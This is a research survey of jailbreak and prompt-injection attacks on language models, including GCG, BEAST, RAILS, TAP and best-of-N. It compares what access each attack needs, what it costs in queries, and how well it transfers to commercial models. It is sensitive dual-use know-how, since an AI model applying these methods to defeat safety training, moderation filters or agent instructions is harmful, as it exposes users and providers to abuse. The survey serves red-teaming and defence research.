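The random-suffix baseline doesn't measure what a gradient adds, because it tests one suffix and never selects among candidates. Ciosek and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing GCG's backward pass with a simple linear model that predicts the gradient from the target's internal state. GCG then checked its candidates as usual. This version succeeded on 50.9% of the HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5 and 19.4% for Llama-2, about the same as with exact gradients, and generated attacks 1.5 to 3 times as fast. It is still a white-box attack, because the attacker needs the weights to train the predictor. The result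 suggests that GCG can work with an imprecise shortlist as long as the final choice is based on forward passes.

### Comparisons with equal computation

Ben-Tov and Sharif made the broadest controlled comparison. They ran 14 search methods against Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B, using the same target strings. Each run used 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, and was limited to roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one original GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached and averaged the ranks, so the best possible score is 1 and the worst is 14.

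PAL, a version of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, had the best average rank, at about 3. GCG averaged about 4.5. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5, the best of the methods without gradients. Two methods must differ by 1.48 ranks for the difference to be statistically significant. PAL and RAL differ by about 2, so the gradient helps on these newer models. GCG and RAL don't differ significantly, so a well-designed search without gradients can match the standard GCG. Ranks don't measure how much lower the loss was, but they agreed closely with a ranking by how harmful the models' answers were.

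BEAST ranked well below these methods. The beam-search methods used less than a tenth of the permitted computation, because they stop when the suffix reaches its full length. The comparison shows that BEAST with its usual settings is weaker than a full GCG run, but not how it would do with a beam wide enough to use the whole budget.

Beam search and gradient-based search may also succeed on different targets. In the feature search by Cardoso and colleagues, GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% of 486 features, doing better in the model's early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods tended to fail on different features. A combined method, which starts with beam search and then alternates between gradient-based swaps and swaps sampled from the model's probabilities, beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%. The combination may help less in jailbreak searches, which have a different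 objective.

### What an attacker gains by not using gradients

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that searches without a backward pass use less memory. These searches can also run on any system that returns suitable probabilities, and they can search jointly over models that split text differently. GCG ranks the entries of one vocabulary, so a joint search over several models normally requires them to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Only 60% of Llama-2's tokens also appear in Qwen's vocabulary, for example.

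RAILS avoids the problem of mismatched tokenizers by converting each candidate to text, which each model's own tokenizer then splits. It adds up the models' losses, giving more weight to models the suffix doesn't yet work on. Nurlanov and colleagues used this method to search on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together, then tried the resulting suffixes on closed commercial models.

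## Is an attack without gradients a black-box attack?

An attack without gradients is not necessarily a black-box attack. "Gradient-free" describes the computation an attack performs, while "black-box" describes the information the attacker receives about the target model. BEAST computes no gradients, but it needs token probabilities that an ordinary chat service does not return.

### Computation and information

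An attack without gradients is not necessarily black-box. Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's backward pass with a simple predictor, but the attacker still needs the model's weights to train it. An attack can also use gradients and still be black-box. In a transfer attack, for example, the attacker can run GCG on an open model, using its gradients, and then send the finished suffix to a closed model that returns only text.

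A third case is *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes its method as gradient-free and black-box. In prompt injection, an attacker's input overrides a developer's instructions to an application. The method changes an injection prompt one token at a time and scores each version with a small classifier. The classifier reads the activations (internal states) of a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. The attacker therefore needs full access to the surrogate but no information from the target. The average success rate on five models was 49.6%, but two of the five also served as surrogates, so the rate on an unfamiliar model may be lower.

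| Attack | Gradients used in the search | What the attacker receives from the model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | the target's own | weights |
| GCG with a gradient predictor | predicted ones | weights |
| GCG as a transfer attack | those of another, open model | text |
| Activation-guided prompt injection | none | text |
| BEAST | none | token probabilities |
| PAIR | none | text |

### Older terms from image classifiers

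Researchers were sorting attacks by the information they use before chat models existed. An image classifier gives a probability to every label in a fixed list, and an attack makes small changes to an image until the classifier picks a wrong label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, distinguished four kinds:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients, as GCG does.
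- Score-based attacks use only the probabilities or logits that the model gives to the labels.
- Transfer-based attacks use information about the training data to train a substitute model, and attack that instead.
- Decision-based attacks use only the model's final decision, such as the top label or a transcribed sentence.

Other researchers often called score-based attacks "oracle" attacks. Brendel and colleagues avoided the word because it doesn't convey what information an attack uses.

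Score-based attacks have no access to gradients, but they can estimate them. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.302 when the attacker makes one pixel value 0.01 higher and 0.298 when it is 0.01 lower. The slope is then 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so measuring every slope this way would take 536,406 queries. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at random in each query. Someone sending text to a chat service can replace a token but cannot change it by 1%, so this method has no direct equivalent there, and token searches score whole replacements.

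Decision-based attacks can be strong even though they use the least information. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, moves it towards the original in small steps, and keeps only the steps after which the label is still wrong. On three ImageNet classifiers, the median squared distance between the resulting image and the original was 25% to 53% larger than with the best of three gradient-based attacks, and smaller than with the other two.

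*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) considers three restrictions on the attacker: few queries, scores for only the most likely labels, and labels without scores. The second restriction resembles top-k logprobs. If the wanted label is not in the list, the attacker has no score to improve. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a solution for a classifier that reported only the top 10 of 1,000 labels. The attack started from an image of the wanted class, so its label was in the list from the beginning. It succeeded on 95.5% of 1,000 images, with an average of 104,342 queries each.

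An image classifier produces one set of scores per image, while a language model produces a set at every position in its answer, each depending on the tokens before it. An attacker may therefore be able to read some of a language model's scores but not the ones a particular attack needs.

### Where token probabilities belong

In the image literature, an attack could use a model's scores and still count as black-box, because a classifier's probabilities are its output and the attacker saw nothing inside the model. A chat model outputs text and computes token probabilities as an intermediate step, so researchers disagree about whether reading those probabilities is still black-box access.

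Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, follow the usage of computer security and software testing. Their definitions concern auditors, who test a model for risks, but apply equally to attackers:

- Black-box access allows someone to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as input embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities.
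- White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model.

They also define "de facto white-box" access, which lets someone run any process on the model without being able to copy its parameters. An auditor with this access could run GCG. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation and training data.

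Casper and colleagues list gradient-free attacks as possible with black-box access, and attacks guided by sampling probabilities as requiring at least grey-box access. BEAST fits both descriptions, but it needs at least grey-box access because its search cannot run without the probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), also about auditing, likewise treats black-box access as the weakest form and lists access to logprobs separately.

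Papers on attacks are less consistent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls both forms of access black-box but adds a qualifier. The attacker sees scores for all possible tokens in the "black-box (with logits)" setting and only the finished output in the "black-box (generation only)" setting. Two papers from November 2025 use "black-box" without a qualifier and with incompatible meanings. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues) presents a jailbreak that alternates between improving a suffix and rewriting the text around it. Its black-box attacker can read the logprobs of the top tokens, up to 20 through OpenAI's interface. *To Survive, I Must Defect* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) places requests inside game-theory scenarios, and its black-box attacker sees only the final text.

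Nurlanov and colleagues call their search, RAILS, grey-box because the attacker sees logits but not weights or gradients. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) defines grey-box access as black-box access plus the top-k tokens and their logprobs at each step of the answer.

Other papers use "grey-box" for information that has nothing to do with token probabilities. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that estimate facts about a training set, such as the share of patients in medical conversations who are women. Its grey-box attacker knows how the developer fine-tuned the model and how large the dataset was, and has similar data. The attack counts words in the text the model generates. Casper and colleagues would call most of this knowledge outside-the-box. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities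 in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, uses "grey-box" for any partial information, including design documents, logs and the limited authority of a compromised insider. Li, Zhang and colleagues define the term more broadly still. Their grey-box attackers have no direct access to parameters but can observe the model's responses, which is true of anyone using a chatbot.

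| Work | Term for text only | Term for token probabilities without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | black-box (generation only) | black-box (with logits) |
| Wang, Geng and colleagues | none | black-box |
| Sun and colleagues | black-box | none |
| Cui and colleagues | black-box | grey-box |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | black-box | grey-box |
| Casper and colleagues | black-box | grey-box |
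| Huang and colleagues | black-box | none; "grey-box" means knowledge of the training |
| Hossain and colleagues | black-box | none; "grey-box" means any partial information |

These differences affect how to read a success rate. If a company stopped returning logprobs, an attacker could no longer run the suffix search in *TASO* directly on its models, but the game-theory attack would work as before. Both papers report their results as black-box. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods.

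### What BEAST has to read

Sadasivan and colleagues' threat model for BEAST says that the attacker can change the text after the user's request, but it doesn't specify what the attacker can observe. The question didn't arise in their experiments, because they ran the open models themselves and could read any probability. The algorithm shows what an attacker without the weights would need to observe.

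For comparison, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes a chat interface that does return some probabilities. For each token of the model's answer, the interface could return the logprob of that token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position.

BEAST samples its candidate tokens from the model's next-token distribution inside the user's turn, before the markers that end it. A chat interface adds those markers itself and reports probabilities only for the answer. Listing more alternatives for each answer token would not give BEAST the probabilities it needs, which are for continuations of the user's message.

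This requirement is the easier one to avoid. BEAST uses the distribution only to draw 15 different tokens, so it doesn't need the probabilities themselves. An attacker could get the same draws from the text output of an interface that continues raw text without a chat template, by requesting one token at a time and discarding repeats. The proposed tokens can also come from another model, as in the experiments by Howe and colleagues. The suffix would then be text that is likely under the other model, and it might be less likely under the target.

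Scoring is harder to replace. The score for the target "Sure, here" depends partly on the probability of "here" after "Sure,", but the interface reports alternatives only to the tokens that the model wrote. If the answer begins "Sorry, I", the list for the second position contains alternatives to "I" after "Sorry,", not the probability of "here" after "Sure,", which forced scoring would provide.

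Even the first token's probability may be missing. In the earlier cake example, the four candidates in the first round gave "Sure," these probabilities:

| Suffix | P("Sure,") | What a list of three alternatives would show |
|---|---|---|
| for my | 0.02 | at most 0.06 |
| for a | 0.05 | at most 0.06 |
| with no | 0.02 | at most 0.06 |
| with fresh | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last column assumes that three refusal openings have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.06 after every suffix. "Sure," appears in the list only after "with fresh". The search keeps two suffixes, so it would keep "with fresh" and pick the other at random from three it cannot tell apart. It would have a one in three chance of keeping "for a", which led to the best suffix in the full search.

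The loss of information could be much worse with a well-trained model. Li and Liu measured a median gap on Llama-3.2-1B at which the leading refusal token is about 330,000 times as probable as the leading affirmative one. A list of five alternatives would probably leave out every affirmative token, and the search would then have no signal until a suffix happened to bring one into the list.

The auto-regressive loss in RAILS fits such an interface better, although Nurlanov and colleagues designed it for a different reason. It counts a later target token only when the model would write the earlier ones itself, so the interface would report that token if it was in the list. But RAILS also mixes in the ordinary loss, which needs forced scoring for the whole target, so the published method also needs more than a chat interface returns.

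The last requirement is a large number of readings, which at BEAST's default settings is 9,361 per request, 8,775 of them for scoring. Someone with the weights can combine scoring with proposals, but someone using an interface that gives readings only for the answer could not. At one call per second, 9,361 calls would take 2.6 hours, compared with 2.65 minutes for the search on one graphics card. Parallel calls would help, but each step depends on the results of the one before, so the search needs at least 79 rounds of calls in sequence. If each call scored only one token of a ten-token target, scoring would take 87,750 readings instead of 8,775.

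Some other grey-box attacks need far less. SPORE, by Cui and colleagues, tries to recover private information, such as a phone number, from an AI agent's memory. It gets the model to write the information in a slightly altered form, then uses the alternatives listed at each position to work out the original. It needs only one query and reads only the probabilities from the model's own answer.

Access to logprobs did not always help SPORE. On GPT-5.4, it recovered the information on the first attempt in 73.4% of cases with logprobs and 69.5% with text only. On GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 44.8% and 60.5%. The comparison isn't equal, because the text-only version could make up to 20 guesses from each answer. SPORE and BEAST are both grey-box attacks, but an interface sufficient for SPORE would not be sufficient for BEAST.

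### Can BEAST attack any model that reveals its probabilities?

BEAST uses a model's token probabilities but not its weights. The GCQ experiment by Hayase and colleagues shows that this kind of search can work on a commercial model if the interface allows forced scoring. BEAST could have scored its candidates in the same way.

But "accessible" can mean the probabilities of five alternatives to each token the model wrote, or the probability of any chosen token after any chosen text. BEAST as published needs the second kind of access, thousands of times per request. Even with access to every probability, researchers who ran BEAST on Llama-2 and Llama-3 found success rates below 10% when they judged complete answers.

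Sadasivan and colleagues do report results on commercial models, but from a transfer attack. They ran the joint search on the two Vicuna models for the first 25 requests in AdvBench, then tried the finished prompts on three other models. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests for Mistral-7B, 40% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 12% for GPT-4-Turbo, or 22, 10 and 3 requests. (The paper's text gives 8% for Mistral, but its table and the documentation that Sadasivan and colleagues published with their code both give 88%.)

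The sample is small, so GPT-4-Turbo's 3 successes in 25 are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The results don't include success rates for the plain requests. Mistral complied with 43% of plain requests in the main experiment, so the suffixes probably don't account for all of its 88% success rate.

Sadasivan and colleagues call this a black-box attack, which is accurate even in the strictest sense, because the commercial models only had to return text. It is therefore not evidence that BEAST can search directly on a commercial model through its logprobs, and they reported no experiment testing that.

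## Which attacks are feasible at each level of access?

An attacker with less access to a model has to make up for the missing information by making more queries or using another model. How much extra work this takes depends heavily on which information is missing.

### Weights and gradients

An attacker with the weights can run every attack described so far, including GCG. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection against AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or banking software. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and GCG searches for 30 tokens to put around it. A search of 800 steps against Qwen3-4B took about 1.5 hours on one high-end graphics card, and the agent then carried out the hidden instruction in 23%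 of trials. A search for one set of tokens that works across 18 tasks took about 22 hours.

An attacker with the weights often doesn't need a suffix. They control the chat template, so they can write the start of the answer themselves, as in the prefilling tests on Llama-2. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. A suffix search on an open model is therefore mainly useful for testing the model or preparing a transfer attack.

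Without the weights, the attacker loses the gradients, the internal states and control of the template. Losing the gradients may matter least. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with random tokens and changed nothing else, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version. That test covered one small model and two groups of tasks, so it is evidence that random tokens work about as well as gradients, but not that they work better.

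An older comparison, in *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger drop in success without the target model's gradients. The paper introduced the PAL and RAL methods that Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked. On Llama-2-7B, an improved GCG using the model's own gradients succeeded on at least 80% of requests. PAL, which takes gradients from another, open model and checks the candidates on the target, reached 48%. RAL, which picks replacements at random, reached 26%. But RAL had only 25,000 queries, about a tenth of GCG's original budget, and RAILS later reached 80% on the same model with ten times as many.

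The attacker also has to pay for queries. Running 256,000 evaluations on their own machine takes some electricity and time, but Sitawarin and colleagues calculated that the same number would have cost $18 per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider can also limit how fast a customer sends queries.

### Probabilities for any chosen text

With forced scoring, an attacker can still optimize a suffix with BEAST, RAILS, GCQ or random search. The number of readings ranges from 9,361 for a default BEAST search to 614,400 for the largest RAILS search on one model. GCQ reduces the number of readings by first using an open model to discard most candidates.

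Safety filters can give attackers this kind of access by design. A moderation service returns a score for each category of harmful content, and these are the scores the attacker wants to lower. In early 2024, Hayase and colleagues searched directly on OpenAI's moderation service for a single 20-token suffix, using 20 harmful strings and 2,000 requests. With the suffix added, 99.2% of 554 other strings passed the filter. About a third of the full set passed without any suffix, so the suffix accounts for roughly the other two thirds.

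Most interfaces give no reading for an unlikely token, so an attacker who uses them has to estimate its probability in some other way.

### What a logprob is worth

The obvious way to estimate a probability from text is to ask many times and count. Suppose a suffix gives the opening "Sure," a probability of *p*, and the attacker collects *n* answers. The standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting this equal to 20% of *p* and solving for *n* gives

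*n* = 25 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| True probability of the opening | Answers needed for a 20% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 2,475 |
| 0.001 | 24,975 |
| 0.000003 | about 8.3 million |

An attacker who sees a single logprob of −6.91 knows that the probability is 0.001. The last row of the table is close to the gap that Li and Liu measured on Llama-3.2-1B.

Returned logprobs are slightly noisy. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt and eight-token target 1,000 times on a GPT-3.5 Turbo model, and the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.068, equivalent to about 7% of the probability. Estimating a probability of 0.001 that precisely by sampling would take about 216,000 answers. The best and worst candidates in their search usually differed in loss by at least 3, so the noise rarely changed which of the two looked better.

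Sampling takes the most queries early in a search, when the target is still very unlikely. Suppose one suffix gives "Sure," a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.002. The search should keep the second. With 1,000 answers for each, the attacker expects to see "Sure," once for the first suffix and twice for the second. The worse suffix would look at least as good by chance in about 39% of such comparisons. Later in the search, 58 answers for each suffix would almost always be enough to tell one at 0.3 from one at 0.6.

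A default BEAST search scores 8,775 candidates. Estimating all their probabilities to within 20% would take about 510,000 sampled answers in total if each probability were 0.3, and about 219 million if each were 0.001. Even with one-token answers, the number of calls would rule out the search.

### Only the most likely tokens

As the cake example showed, a list of top-k logprobs tends to omit the target's probability when the target is unlikely, which is also when that probability takes many samples to estimate.

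One way around this is to start from a better prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that a list of 20 tokens is enough for random search, because a handwritten prompt can usually bring the desired first word into the list. On GPT-4 Turbo, their template alone succeeded on 28% of requests, and adding random search and a suffix carried over from easier requests raised this to 96%. The same template never succeeded on GPT-4o, and adding random search barely helped. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests alone and 100% with random search, so most of the success on that model came from the handwritten template.

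Another way to get the target token's logprob uses a feature that lets callers add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Sitawarin and colleagues used it to push the target token into the list, then calculated what its logprob would have been without the push. This took two queries per target token. Scoring one candidate against a typical 18-token target therefore takes 36 queries, so a budget of 25,000 queries allows only 21 steps with 32 candidates each. They saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as its answer departed from the target, much like the auto-regressive loss in RAILS. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests to one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an average of $0.88 per success. It stopped working in March 2024, when OpenAI changed the feature so that the added constant no longer affected the listed logprobs.

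A slower method needs only the token the model outputs and that token's logprob. If adding 13 to the logit of "Sure," makes it the most likely token and adding 12 doesn't, its original logit was between 12 and 13 below the highest. Each further call halves this interval, so the number of calls grows only logarithmically with the precision, as *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains. OpenAI's interface allowed additions of up to 100, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). From that starting range, nine calls determine the gap to within 0.2, which is roughly the 20% precision used above. That is far fewer than 25,000 calls, but the candidates of one BEAST search would still need about 79,000 calls for the first target token alone.

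### Fine-tuning services that report a loss

Fine-tuning services, like chat interfaces, can reveal probabilities. Several companies will train a copy of their model on example inputs and outputs that a customer supplies. The service reports a loss so that the customer can follow the training, and that loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the example outputs.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that the training loss reported during fine-tuning can substitute for forced scoring on Google's Gemini models. When fine-tuning barely changes the model, the reported loss approximates the negative logprob of the output under the original model. The values were noisy and came back in shuffled order, but they could still guide a search. The resulting prompt injections succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on a standard benchmark. The attack used neither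 Gemini's weights, which were not public, nor logprobs from its chat interface.

The researchers reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google stopped customers from choosing such tiny training steps and from training on fewer than four examples at a time, which makes it harder to match a loss to a single input. These limits also affect honest customers, who use the same settings to tune their models. Labunets and colleagues note that other companies' services give customers similar control over training.

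### Text only

An attacker who sees only the target's text can use scores from another model in place of the missing probabilities. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, the target answers them, and a judge model scores the answers. TAP drops the lowest-scoring versions, and the attacking model rewrites the others after reading the target's replies. PAIR works similarly but without the branching.

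TAP did better than GCG in the agent experiments, although GCG had access to the weights. Against Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues measured a success rate of 44.6% for TAP and 23.0% for GCG, and a search took 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG. With their settings, TAP tries roughly a hundred prompts per search, while GCG scores 204,800 candidates. Each TAP prompt is a new piece of readable text, and the judge scores the agent's whole response, so the attacker can learn more from one query than from the probability of a few opening words.

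The results depend on the attacking model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the prompts instead of GPT-5, the success rate for prompts meant to work on many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Attacking models sometimes refused, and a few wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. The judge was also unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of the attacks it marked as successful had failed when the researchers checked whether the agent had done the task. Against GPT-5 as the target, TAP succeeded in only 4.5% of trials, though at least one of four searches succeeded on about 14% of the tasks.

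A simpler method is to keep trying. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes small random changes to a request, samples an answer to each version, and stops at the first success. It needs only text access and a judge to detect success. Success is often a matter of luck. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again at a temperature of 1, text prompts produced a harmful answer only 30% of the time on average. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a formula for the expected number of attempts. If *k* of *M* stored answers were successes, the first success comes on average at attempt (*M* + 1)/(*k* + 1), so 4 successes in 100 answers mean about 20 attempts. The formula holds only if the attempts differ, so repeating one fixed prompt gains nothing if the model always gives the same answer.

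The original work fitted a power law to how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the rates don't follow one cleanly. Extrapolating from a hundred attempts to many thousands is therefore risky.

Some text-only services also let the caller write the start of the answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this with their template on six Claude models, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported 100% success on each without suffix search. However, their judge made many false positives on Claude 2.1. Brůna and colleagues reported 1% success on Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that this has become much harder on newer Claude models.

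Nasr and colleagues considered current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text, namely reinforcement learning, human testers and search guided by a language model. Attackers with only text access are therefore not limited to weak attacks, but they can't run the token searches described earlier on the target itself.

### Transfer from open models

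An attack that needs token probabilities can be transferred to a model that returns only text. The attacker runs the search on an open model and tries the resulting prompts on the target, which takes a few queries to the target per request instead of thousands.

Sitawarin and colleagues say transfer can work because many models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and because developers often train open models on conversations with commercial ones. If so, transfer should work better between some pairs of models than others, which fits the results that Hayase and colleagues recount. GCG suffixes made on Vicuna models worked on GPT-4 for 46% of requests and on Google's Bard for 66%, but on Claude for only 2%.

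BEAST's prompts worked much less often when transferred to other models. They succeeded on 100% and 96% of requests for the two Vicuna models used in the search, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 12% for GPT-4-Turbo.

Nurlanov and colleagues did better with RAILS, reporting 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The first two figures come from prompts made on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen, but those prompts reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. The 22.0% comes from a separate search that used Llama-3 in place of Llama-2, and its prompts did worse on the other two targets. RAILS also tried up to 20 prompts per request. If the test set again had 41 requests, the gap between 12.2% and 22.0% is four requests.

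Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than suffixes of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked better on the source model. The researchers suggest that long suffixes fit peculiarities of that model. They also think using several tokenizers helped transfer, because suffixes made on several models split into more similar tokens across models. The difference was small, with 84.0% of tokens shared, compared with 81.1% for suffixes made on one model.

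### Transfer to models of 2025 and 2026

Token-level suffixes have generally done worse on models later than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2023 and 2024. *TAO-Attack* (2026) built one suffix on Vicuna-7B that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low. *SALSA* (2026) tested an earlier method that trains a model to write suffixes. With 100 tries per request, the method reached 98% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but one version reached only 22% on GPT-4o. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports more favourable transfer results, with tokens optimised on Vicuna-7B and placed at chosen positions in the prompt working on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at rates similar to or above those of the original GCG suffixes.

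Hofer and colleagues used GCG to make injections on Qwen3-4B, kept only cases that had worked there, and tested them on newer models. Injections meant to work on many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on a much larger Qwen3 model. They rarely worked on models from other companies, succeeding 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

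Readable prompts can transfer much better. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) searched for made-up conversations that lead up to a harmful request, using only the target's text output and a judge's scores. On the open model gpt-oss-120b, the search produced a substantially harmful answer for 40% of requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. The researchers then sent 40 of the most successful conversations, unchanged, to commercial models. The table compares these rates with those for suffixes and injections.

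| Attack | Model used for the search | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST suffixes | Vicuna-7B and 13B | GPT-3.5-Turbo 40%, GPT-4-Turbo 12% |
| RAILS suffixes | Llama-2, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.2%, GPT-4 Turbo 12.2% |
| RAILS suffixes | Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen | GPT-3.5 Turbo 61.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 41.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 22.0% |
| GCG prompt injections | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7%, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 below 2% |
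| Conversations from *ContextualJailbreak* | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 70%, Gemini 3 Flash 70%, Claude Opus 4.7 17.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% |

The rows use different requests, judges and numbers of tries, so small differences between them mean little. The rate in the last row may be too high, because gpt-oss-120b also judged the answers, and the search had already selected conversations that this judge scored highly. The rate on GPT-5 was 17.5% when counting only answers with the maximum score. This is still far from the results of the GCG injections, which suggests that a text-only attacker gains more from practising on a good open model than from running a suffix search on a small one. The choice of practice model also matters, since conversations found on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 worked on gpt-oss-120b only 2% of the time.

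*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that strong open models make transfer a major risk for closed ones, because attackers can optimise a jailbreak on an open model and reuse it on a closed one. The results for conversations support this better than the results for suffixes. Developers have since released newer versions of all these commercial models, and these tests don't cover them.

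### Attacks and costs by level of access

The costs below come from the studies above and are for one request or task unless stated otherwise.

| Access | Attacks that become possible | Cost | What the next level down takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | GCG, prefilling, further training to remove refusals | GCG: 256,000 forward and 500 backward passes | gradients, internal states, control of the template, free queries |
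| Probability of any chosen text | BEAST, RAILS, GCQ, random search; similar searches through a reported fine-tuning loss | 9,361 readings for BEAST, up to 614,400 for RAILS, at most 20 cents for most GCQ strings | probabilities of unlikely tokens |
| Top-k logprobs of generated tokens | random search from a prompt that already puts the target word in the list; SPORE | up to 10,000 queries per random-search run, plus a handwritten template; one query for SPORE | all probabilities |
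| Text only | TAP, PAIR, best-of-N sampling; transfer of BEAST, GCG or RAILS prompts; prefilling if the service allows it | about 100 prompts for a TAP search; a full search on open models plus up to 20 queries for RAILS transfer | – |

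## What do model providers reveal, and does withholding probabilities help?

Which attacks a customer can run against a commercial model depends on what the provider's interface returns. Most flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since late 2025 return no logprobs, or return them only when the model answers without reasoning first. Some older models and many hosted open-weight models still return them.

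### What the interfaces return

The table combines a list from Hsiao (2026), *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, with information on GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Model | Date | Logprobs | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | no | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | – |
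| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | only without reasoning | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | no | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | November 2025 and February 2026 | no | – |
| all Claude models | – | no | – |

OpenAI's rule on logprobs depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* states that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for logprobs only when the effort is "none", the default for both. Requests for them at other settings produce an error, as do requests to the original GPT-5 models. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting. The changelog entry for its release on September 3, 2026 lists logprobs as unsupported and gives no reason. The entry for GPT-6.2, dated November 17, doesn't mention them.

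It is less clear whether the smaller GPT-6 models return logprobs. Some of them can run without reasoning, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs when the reasoning effort is not "none", which suggests that the models return them when it is "none". But according to the documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building on several companies' models, no GPT-6 or later model supports logprobs, and the toolkit deletes the setting.

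API behaviour doesn't always match the documentation, either. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported server errors when they asked GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives per token. A later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 alternatives succeeded.

The setting that returns logprobs is also the most useful one for a suffix search, because the model writes no reasoning between the prompt and the target string.

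Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where developers could request 1 to 20 alternatives per token. Google later withdrew them from Gemini 3 models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned logprobs until that day, but now rejected the request. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or deliberate. The reply was that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs, but it gave no reason.

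Providers control whether callers can prefill the start of an answer separately from whether they can see logprobs. In 2026, Brůna and colleagues could prefill answers on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but providers can set this differently for each model, so newer models may differ. Having both permissions comes close to forced scoring. A caller who can prefill "Sure," and see the most likely next tokens can get the probability of "here" if it is likely enough to be listed.

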